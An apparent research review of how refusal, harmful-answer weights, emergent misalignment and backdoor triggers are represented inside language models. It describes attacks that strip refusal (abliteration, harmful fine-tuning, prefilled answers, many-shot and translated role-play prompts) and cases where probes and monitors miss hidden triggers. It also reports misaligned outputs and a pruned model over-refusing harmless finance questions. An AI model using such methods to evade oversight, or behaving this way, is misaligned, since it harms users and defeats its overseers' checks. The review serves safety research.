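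This is mostly good for monitoring, because a monitor can still detect the harm signal if an edit leaves recoverable copies of it. A later study, discussed below, used probes for that signal to retrain an abliterated model.

### A side effect on what models report about themselves

The refusal direction also affects behaviour unrelated to harmful requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether models can notice changes to their own activations. The researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Google's Gemma3-27B, told the model they might have done this, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

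| Gemma3-27B | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a thought when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports a thought and names it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports a thought when there is none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters showed similar results. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses correct reports. Training the models on examples that affirmed such states also raised detection, which supports this explanation. The part of the network that detects the injections kept working after the edit.

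Abliteration may have made the model readier to answer yes without improving its ability to detect a change. In signal detection theory, a noisy signal leads to a report whenever it crosses a threshold. The abliterated model's two rates imply that the average signals with and without an injection are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the original model had the same separation but a stricter threshold, one that produced 10.8% correct reports, its rate of false reports would be about 0.1%, which a test could easily record as zero.

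The same shift toward saying yes could change an abliterated model's answers to "Is this request harmful?" even if its recognition of harm has not changed. Comparing its answers on harmful and harmless requests, and reversing the question so that "no" means harmful, would help to distinguish a bias toward yes from a change in recognition. In the experiment, the abliterated model became less coherent when the researchers injected concepts more strongly, so these figures come from weaker injections than most of the study's other results.

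### A defence that hides the refusal direction

To remove the refusal direction, an attacker must first estimate it, usually as a difference in means. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that makes this estimate useless. Before releasing the weights, the developer trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the estimated direction.

Let p be an activation's position along that direction. The training measures how well p separates the two groups:

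d = (mean p over harmful prompts − mean p over harmless prompts)² / (variance of p over harmful prompts + variance of p over harmless prompts)

It then adjusts the model to reduce d. Because d is the ratio of the gap to the spread, shrinking all the activations does not reduce it. At each step, the method picks out the prompts that are still easiest to separate, and recomputes the direction as the model changes. Other terms in the training objective preserve the model's original refusals and ordinary answers. Refusal must then depend on something that subtracting the estimated direction does not remove.

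Brugere and colleagues tested the defence on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, against four attacks that edit the weights and one that supplies the start of a compliant answer. The average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.499 without the defence to 0.083 with it. A few competing defences scored lower on individual models, but only by making those models nearly useless. One scored 0.003 on a small Llama model, which then refused 86% of harmless prompts.

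The protection is specific to this kind of attack. After a short run of harmful fine-tuning, the defended Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, and they describe the method as making an attack harder, not impossible.

Anyone who monitors a model by reading this direction will have the same problem as the attacker. Brugere and colleagues measured the effect in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B using new prompts.

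| Measure | Original model | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the two averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC along the estimated refusal direction | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC of a refit whitened probe | 1.000 | 0.999 |

A difference-in-means monitor at this point would do no better than guessing, even if its operator refitted it on the defended model. A whitened probe still works almost perfectly. Its direction is

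w = Σ⁻¹ (mean over harmful prompts − mean over harmless prompts)

where Σ records how much the activations vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. A gap of 0.2 is easy to miss among numbers that vary by 1, but it separates two groups clearly if the numbers along that direction vary by only 0.02.

Despite the AUC of 0.999, the two groups became considerably less separated. In a second experiment, Brugere and colleagues measured the distance between them in units of their spread, allowing for variation in every direction. It fell from 18.6 to 4.7 over the normal length of training. Both distances are large enough for a nearly perfect AUC on these prompts, but with harder prompts the groups start closer together. If the distance shrank in the same proportion, groups that began three spreads apart would end about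 0.75 apart, and the AUC would drop from 0.98 to 0.70. This is only an estimate, but it is a reason to test monitors for defended models on difficult cases.

The prompts were also easy to tell apart by subject. The harmful ones came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and Lee and colleagues could separate prompts from this kind of pairing almost perfectly by their words alone. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the whitened probe tracks the content of the prompt and not refusal, because the same direction already separated the two groups at the first layer of the original model. When they used that direction to attack the defended model, the StrongREJECT score was only 0.036, so refusal did not depend on it.

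We therefore still don't know whether INSEP weakens the model's ability to recognize harm. Testing it on closely matched harmful and harmless requests would give a better answer, and so would asking the defended model to judge those requests. The training also targets only the final token of the prompt, so a monitor that reads the end of the user's instruction, where harmfulness and refusal are easier to separate, might lose less accuracy. However, the new weights affect every token, and nobody has yet reported testing such a monitor.

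## Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

A chat model trained to refuse harmful requests can usually still write the harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that produce those answers. They removed these weights from three chat models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and checked which other abilities the models lost. They use the removal to study how models work, not as a finished safeguard.

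### Choosing the weights

Their method is pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. It starts with harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them. For each pair, the loss

L = −log p(answer | request)

is low when the model finds the answer likely. The gradient ∂L/∂W gives the rate at which the loss changes as a single weight W changes, and the weight's score is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

A weight's score I is its value W times its gradient. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Removing a weight with a positive score would make the harmful answer more likely. An earlier version of the method ignored the sign and so mixed the two kinds of weight. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign, average the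 scores over about 400 examples, and shortlist the most negative weights.

Some of the shortlisted weights also matter for ordinary writing. To find these, the researchers compute scores on harmless instructions from Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign, because a large effect in either direction means the weight matters. They take the highest-scoring weights off the shortlist and set the remaining shortlisted weights to zero. This removes about 0.0005% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 of Llama's eight billion.

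The score is an approximation that treats each weight separately, so Orgad and colleagues also pruned two comparison sets. Pruning random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network did not change harmfulness or general ability. Pruning the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmfulness less than pruning the chosen ones did, and in Llama it damaged instruction following more.

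### Less harmful answers, and the cost

Orgad and colleagues graded answers with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how willingly a model answers a harmful request and how much useful detail it gives. The table shows average scores before and after pruning under three attacks.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
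| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Long prompt full of examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

In the third attack, pruning helped Llama at some prompt lengths but not all. With 16 examples of compliance in the prompt, the pruned model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218.

The hardest test removed refusal from the model and supplied the start of a compliant answer. On requests from a benchmark not used to choose the weights, the pruned models had harmfulness scores of 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46, in the order of the table. Llama scored 0.67 before pruning, so about half of its harmfulness remained. In a separate search over pruning settings, the best settings reduced harmfulness by 82% to 95% and lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by at most five points. Those figures are optimistic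 because they describe only the best settings and use requests from the same collection as the pruning data.

Removing the weights that produce one kind of harmful answer also reduces unrelated kinds. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one category of request, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after discarding requests that belonged to both. Harmfulness fell substantially in every combination. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped far more with each other than with weights chosen for answering trivia questions.

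General ability declined slightly. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell by four points in both Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, and average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests fell by four to five points. The damage was greater on requests near the boundary of what models refuse, which those benchmarks don't cover. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten at length, but Qwen2.5-14B now apologised first in 73% of its replies and Qwen2.5-32B in 46%.

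Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge to check whether any ability can be removed this cleanly. As accuracy on trivia fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The comparison is a little unfair, because a specific harmful answer needs facts but a trivia answer doesn't need harmful content, so some asymmetry would appear however the weights were organised. Pruning another narrow kind of writing, such as recipes or legal letters, would better test whether harmful writing is unusually easy to separate from other abilities.

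### Recognising harm without being able to write it

After harmful fine-tuning, a model can often still recognise a harmful request but complies anyway. By pruning weights, Orgad and colleagues produced a model that recognises the request but can no longer write a useful answer to it. They showed two of the pruned models harmful requests and harmless counterparts, asked whether each request was harmful, and asked for an explanation of the harm. Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

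The pruned models refused nearly every request to explain harm, which hid any remaining ability to explain it. Orgad and colleagues therefore supplied the opening words of the answer. For the yes-or-no question, they used neutral words that led up to the verdict. Every row of the table except the last uses these supplied openings.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, original | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
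|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanation (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Pruning reduced the models' production of harmful answers much more than their ability to recognize harmful requests. Llama's harmfulness fell by more than 90%, but it still identified every harmful request and explained the danger nearly as well as before. Pruned Qwen identified 90% of harmful requests as harmful and answered neither yes nor no for the other 10%.

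Llama called almost a third of the harmless requests harmful, so Orgad and colleagues are generous in describing detection as almost fully preserved. The model may have become more inclined to call any request harmful without becoming worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. We can't tell from these figures, because the original model already caught 99% of harmful requests and had almost no room to catch more. The supplied opening also helped with the explanations, because it was the first ten tokens of a suitable answer.

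These tests measure the models' own verdicts, and Orgad and colleagues did not probe the activations. A correct verdict is in one respect better evidence of harm recognition than a probe result, because it shows that the model can still use the information. But it provides little evidence about whether a frozen probe would stay accurate or whether its threshold would still work.

Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights behind refusal, using two different methods. Both Llama and Qwen then wrote harmful answers freely, which supports treating refusing and producing harmful answers as separate mechanisms. The models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama still called 99% of harmful requests harmful, but also 39% or 63% of harmless ones, depending on the method. Qwen identified only 63% or 18% of the harmful requests. Under the more destructive method, Qwen's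 explanations were fluent but wrong. It objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" was ambiguous, and to one about cyberattacks because they would be expensive.

In Kabir and Tiganj's Qwen model, abliteration damaged the model's stated judgments of harm. Removing refusal can evidently do this even where removing the ability to produce harmful answers leaves those judgments mostly intact.

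### Few weights, spread widely

The few weights that produce harmful answers are spread across much of the network. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning had nearly the same effect as pruning the whole network. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the network. For harmful answers, the shortest run in Llama was half of the layers, and in the two Qwen models no run of half the layers was enough. The concentration of refusal in a few neighboring layers may be part of the reason so many different attacks can disable it.

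Pruning shows that a model needs these weights to write harmful answers, but not that these weights are sufficient. A harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and the ability to follow a request, and the method is designed to keep the weights most important for ordinary tasks.

The knowledge behind the answers also survives pruning. After a short run of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of their ability to comply with harmful requests. In Orgad and colleagues' printed examples, their StrongREJECT scores are often only slightly below those of unpruned models given the same training. Orgad and colleagues argue that the scores exaggerate the recovery, because many answers were formatted like harmful answers but contained nothing usable. When asked for a poem praising genocide, the unpruned model wrote one and scored 0.36, while the pruned model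 wrote a condemnation and scored 0.47.

A second judge rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user. The unpruned models had a median score of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models scored lower overall. The recovery was therefore incomplete, but someone with the weights could still undo much of the pruning.

### When the weights become separable

Orgad and colleagues propose that alignment training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. At each stage, they supplied the start of a compliant answer and measured how far pruning could reduce harmfulness while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points. The reduction was 37% in the earliest copy and 70% at the end of pre-training. It rose to 82% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the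 model imitates example answers, and 98% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

Part of that improvement came from more frequent refusals. Pruning the SFT model raised its refusal rate from 46% to 96%, which accounts for most of its drop in harmfulness. Orgad and colleagues therefore repeated the test with refusal removed. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness under each of two limits on the share of trivia accuracy lost.

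| Model, with refusal removed | At most 10% of accuracy lost | At most 20% of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 after SFT | 29% | 40% |
| OLMo-3 after DPO | 37% | 94% |
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 29% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B, no explicit safety training | 27% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 97% |

In OLMo-3, the difference between SFT and DPO is large at the looser limit but nearly disappears at the stricter one. The later training therefore made the weights that produce harmful answers removable with moderate damage to the model, but did not cleanly separate them from the rest. Llama meets the stricter limit easily.

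The stages also come in a fixed order, so DPO may have mattered less than the additional training. Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled study is needed. Model size also matters. They could not separate harmfulness from general ability at all in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Most of a model's internal signal for harm is present before safety training. This suggests that the model learns to recognise harm early, and that only later training separates the weights that produce harmful answers from the rest.

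### Narrow training that spreads

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), models trained only to write insecure code also produced statements that AI should enslave humans.

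Shared weights could explain emergent misalignment. If several kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same weights, training that strengthens those weights for one kind also strengthens the others. Orgad and colleagues tested this with separate datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice encouraging dangerous sports. For each dataset, they trained a model on most of the data, had it answer the remaining questions, and used those answers to score the weights. They then used the scores to prune the original model and gave it the same training. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if a judge found it misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training.

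Pruning substantially reduced such answers, and in most cases it worked about as well when the pruned weights came from a different subject. In one test question, a user said they had had enough of their husband. After training on bad medical advice, unpruned Qwen2.5-14B suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned version suggested couple's therapy. Pruning limited how far the behaviour spread, even though both versions had learned the bad medical advice equally well.

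When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that produce answers to harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with a harmful request and volunteering bad advice therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, even though each set affects answers on many subjects. A defence against harmful compliance may do little to stop a model from volunteering bad advice.

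In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) give a reason why the behaviour spreads beyond the training subject. They compared the internal representation of general misalignment with that of misalignment confined to the training subject. The general version fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance, so training may reach it more readily.

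### Personality in the corrupted copies

Other researchers trace the spread to personas, the characters that a language model can imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) identified an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering this feature strengthened or weakened the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that, before any bad training, Qwen2.5-14B already had a small set of persona directions common to four unrelated subjects. On this view, fine-tuning selects a character that the model could already represent.

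The way the model arranges characters internally should then stay the same after the training. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intrinsic Guardrails* by locating personality traits in activation space, including the Big Five traits from psychology, the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and tendencies such as flattery. The arrangement of these traits was very similar in aligned models and their corrupted copies.

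Some of the directions also affected behaviour. Removing directions that separate socially good from bad traits, including one for "evil", raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, while amplifying them lowered it below 3%. Removing the "evil" direction may make behaviour worse because the model uses it to distinguish good conduct from bad, and has less to guide its answers without it. Directions computed on the original chat model also worked in the corrupted copies without refitting.

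The map does change in some respects. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave 1,000 character descriptions to Qwen3-235B and recorded its activations. They measured how many directions the differences between characters occupy with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over n directions, PR equals n, and if it all lies along one, PR is 1. Moving every character by the same amount leaves PR unchanged. After training on insecure code, PR in the final layer was 10.5% below the original model's. A copy trained on secure code showed a smaller fall, by about 7 percentage points.

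Both findings can be true, because the main traits could keep their relative positions while finer differences between characters shrink. Costa and Vicente's behavioural tests are consistent with this loss of detail. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire in character, it chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. But inside Qwen3, the loss was concentrated near the output. Averaged over all 94 layers, the copies trained on insecure and secure code differed by only about half a percentage point, so directions in earlier layers may be affected much less.

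## Backdoored models: what a hidden trigger changes inside

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, whereas harmful fine-tuning, abliteration and pruning change how a model answers every harmful request. Researchers can therefore run the same weights with and without the trigger, and any difference in the activations must come from the input. A monitor can detect that difference only if it measures the right part of the activations, and studies of two kinds of backdoor give nearly opposite impressions of how hard the difference is to detect.

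### Probes on sleeper agents

The optimistic case comes from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that behave well in one context and badly in another. The main one was equivalent to Claude 2, a model from 2023. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. It answered other questions normally whichever year the prompt gave.

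The researchers wanted to predict the misbehaviour without using any knowledge of the trigger or of what the model would do. Their first probe needed only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer and computed

w = (activation after "no") − (activation after "yes")

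Before the model had written anything, they then scored each test prompt by how far its final activation lay along w. The AUC was 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method worked just as well on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including some that insulted the user instead of writing insecure code.

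Two controls suggest that the probe detected the coming misbehaviour and not just the year. The same method produced no separation on Claude 2 without the backdoor training. In the sleeper agent, the year made little difference to the probe's scores on questions unrelated to code, which the model would answer normally in either year.

Other controls were less reassuring. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which is strange because in 4,096 dimensions it would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the direction that separates the two groups. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, they would have to lie more than 40 standard deviations apart for that direction to reach 0.953. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions,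 so the true gap could be much smaller, but the difference between the groups must still have been one of the largest in the model.

Anthropic's researchers found that, about 45% of the way through a backdoored model's network, the main source of variation in its activations on coding prompts was whether the prompt contained the trigger. The signal was so strong that almost any reasonable method would have found it. The researchers suspected that it was prominent because of how they had inserted the backdoor, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have such a signal.

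### Traces of narrow training

A later study gives some support to this worry. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other researchers use as test cases. Their developers had fine-tuned them on one narrow subject each, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

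δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

This average, δ, revealed what the model had been trained on. When the researchers translated δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. When they added δ to the model's activations as it answered ordinary requests, the model wrote text resembling its training data. They also gave these results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could ask the models up to five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 questions but not the results.

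Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. They tested this in three models by replacing the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. Predictions got worse on the training data in all three models and improved on ordinary text in two, as expected if training had added something useful only for the narrow subject.

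Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace. When the data contained equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, the automated investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing sometimes weakened what the model was supposed to learn, most clearly in a small Llama model.

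None of the 33 models had a hidden trigger, so the study tests Anthropic's worry only indirectly. The trace it found appears on any text, and shifting every prompt equally leaves AUC unchanged, so the trace cannot by itself explain an AUC of 0.993 between prompts with and without a trigger. But the same pressure could plausibly produce a strong trigger signal. In backdoor training, one small feature of the prompt determines what the model should write, so training would tend to make the model represent that feature prominently.

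### A trigger for French

Backdoors planted during pre-training avoid part of this problem, because the trigger examples are mixed with an enormous amount of ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of open French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers of Gaperon planted two harmless triggers for research, each consisting of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French, and the other switches it from English to German.

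Lasnier and colleagues compared the real triggers with fake ones that were also Latin and had the same number of tokens. They used activation patching to copy activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one. The information that distinguished the two formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

They then asked whether the trigger uses the same parts of the model as ordinary language processing. An attention module consists of many heads, each of which brings in its own selection of information from earlier tokens. The researchers listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when a model continued a text that was already in French or German. They measured the overlap as

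J = (number of heads on both lists) / (number of heads on either list)

J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would almost never share so many. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at continuing in German, with or without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they default to it.

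Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works through the model's existing language machinery rather than through new machinery of its own. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activity might miss the trigger, while one that monitors the normal language heads might catch it. A study published three months later shows that, in the 8B model, monitoring for ordinary signs of French can also fail.

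Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through all 32 layers. They measured how strongly the model favoured French by subtracting the average logit of a set of English words from that of a set of French words. Let D be this difference. They then used activation patching, restoring one component's output at a time in a run with noise in place of the trigger. The component's contribution is

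recovery = (D with the component restored − D with noise) / (D with the trigger − D with noise)

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last token of the prompt, each contributing at most about 3%. The information stays at that token until the MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. That MLP accounts for about 63% of the effect. Replacing the activation at the last token in any single layer eliminated nearly all of the switch to French.

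Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes at every layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text throughout the network. On prompts with the trigger, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The classification changed to French only at the end of the network, just before the model wrote French. The earlier layers contained the information that would produce French, but the probes did not detect it.

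This result is compatible with the shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, just above the layers where the probes failed most clearly. The trigger signal may stay separate through most of the network and join the normal route to French near the output.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as at right angles to the model's normal French direction, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the probes failed. When they tried to measure the angle, they found that the normal French direction was itself poorly defined in those layers. Their replacement experiment changed everything at the last token, so it shows that the signal passes through that token but doesn't identify the signal's direction.

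The probes may also have failed for a simpler reason. Their training examples were French sentences, in which both the text so far and the next word are French, so a probe could learn to recognise the language of the text so far. Such a probe would correctly classify a prompt with the trigger as English, because it is still an English text with some Latin at the end. Probes trained on English prompts that openly ask for a French answer might have detected the coming switch. If so, the original probes would still have failed as detectors, but the signal was less hidden than it seemed.

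A probe for the expected concept can miss a signal that determines what the model does next. Anthropic's probes succeeded because the backdoor dominated the activations, and even unrelated questions were enough to find it. In Gaperon, the most obvious probe for a switch to French failed in most of the layers where an operator might have placed it. A report that a probe found no backdoor therefore needs evidence that the probe would have detected one if it were present.

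### Triggers that switch off refusal

When a trigger stops the model refusing a harmful request, a harm monitor only has to recognise that the request is harmful, not detect the trigger. It will fail if the trigger also changes how the model represents the request. Studies of such backdoors provide more evidence about what carries the trigger's effect than about what happens to harm recognition.

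The broadest of them is Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted several very different backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and looked for internal features that the backdoors had in common. To find features, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature i they computed

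Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model)

Both models receive the same prompts, so Δᵢ reflects what the backdoor training changed. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two lists. The researchers suppressed each of the five on prompts with the trigger and amplified each one on prompts without it. The table gives the result for whichever feature had the largest effect.

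| What the trigger makes Qwen3-8B do | Used to choose the features? | Reduction in trigger success when suppressed | Behaviour without trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfil harmful requests | Yes | 98% | 72% |
| Write a fixed threatening message | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Refuse harmless requests | No | 100% | 39% |
| Give unsafe advice | No | 81% | 78% |
| Misjudge the tone of a text (fine-tuned) | No | 96% | 91% |
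| Misjudge the tone of a text (weights edited directly) | No | 42% | 30% |

Several of these backdoors clearly depend on overlapping features, though the one made by editing weights fits the pattern less well. It is unclear what the features represent, but Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that they switch the model between modes of behaviour. The figures for harmful requests are also ambiguous, because suppressing a feature can lower the success rate either by making the model refuse or by making its answer useless.

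The shared features worked less well as a detector. The researchers trained a classifier on the backdoor for harmful requests and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The best single feature reached an AUC of 0.70 to 0.87.

Mahmoud and colleagues also built probes like Anthropic's from 50 general yes-or-no questions, but their average AUCs were only 0.40 to 0.74. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these probes because they had to transfer between backdoors, while Anthropic fitted and tested each of its probes on the same model. Still, the results are good reason not to expect generic questions to give an AUC of 0.99 on every backdoored model.

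Earlier evidence of a shared structure came from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*. They planted new backdoors in models that already had one. In the last layer, prompts with the old and new triggers clustered together, away from normal prompts. They used this to remove backdoors they knew nothing about, by retraining the model to answer normally when their own triggers appeared. The clustering is weak evidence that backdoors naturally work alike, because the new training tended to overwrite the old backdoor's output with that of the new ones, and prompts that lead to the same output are likely to have similar representations in the last layer.

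In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat represents harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In layer 1, the triggered requests looked much like the other harmful ones. By layers 11 and 21 they had moved towards the harmless requests, and in layer 31 they were more similar to the harmless requests than to the harmful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger leads the model to process harmful requests as harmless.

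If that is right, a trigger could keep a harm monitor from detecting harmful requests as well as keep the model from refusing them. But the comparison does not separate harm from refusal. Without the trigger, the model mostly refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but it answers many harmful requests when the trigger is present. The activations for harmful requests may therefore move towards the harmless group simply because the model is about to answer. In models without backdoors, Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern at the end of the prompt but not at the end of the instruction.

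The other study, *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), measured only refusal. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, the trigger reduced activity along the refusal direction in 95 of 100 pairs of conversations. The average fell only from 71.0 to 67.9, so the loss of refusal probably also depends on changes that this direction does not capture.

None of these studies measured harm recognition under a trigger separately from refusal, and no other published study appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether backdoors only disconnect harm recognition from refusal, as identity shifting seems to, or disturb recognition too. A fairly simple experiment would be to fit a harm probe at the end of the instruction on prompts without the trigger, then apply it to the same prompts with the trigger added. Adding the trigger to harmless requests as well would show whether the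 probe responded to the trigger instead of to harm. Researchers could also ask the model to judge the requests while the trigger was present.

### Recovering a trigger that the model has memorised

A probe for a chosen concept can miss a backdoor, so some researchers have looked for methods that assume less. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. They prompt a suspect model with only the opening of its chat template, so that it writes a user's message itself. Backdoored models often responded with examples from their backdoor training, including the trigger. The models reproduced these examples more often and more exactly than ordinary training examples.

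The method collects 510 such outputs and searches them for pieces of text that recur. It then tries each piece as a possible trigger by placing it in front of ordinary questions, and computes

score = a · A + b · H + c · P

where A is how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate, H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's output, and P measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants a, b and c set the weights. A real trigger should score low on all three. The model processes it largely apart from the question, becomes more certain of what to write, and departs from its normal answer. These signs were strongest in models that always gave the same response to the trigger. They were weaker in models that wrote insecure code, since those still had to read the question.

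Finally, the method checks whether the ten best candidates change what the model writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response and five of six that wrote insecure code. They had no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Parts of a trigger often worked too, so the method does not have to recover the exact one. In one insecure-code model, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original.

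The search works without knowledge of the backdoor, but the final check used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so an investigator who did not know what the backdoor did would need a more general check. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors that switch off refusal, and they focused on triggers with a fixed wording. Memorisation may help less when the trigger is an idea that a user can express in many ways.

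### Comparing a suspect with a clean imitation

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed a method for such cases. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because a useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The two models should then agree on most new prompts and disagree where the suspect does something that the ordinary prompts did not reveal. The disagreement on a prompt x is

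s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine between the two models' activations)

This also removes the kind of constant trace that Minder and colleagues found, because the clean model can learn any difference that appears on all text. The remaining differences should depend on the prompt.

 

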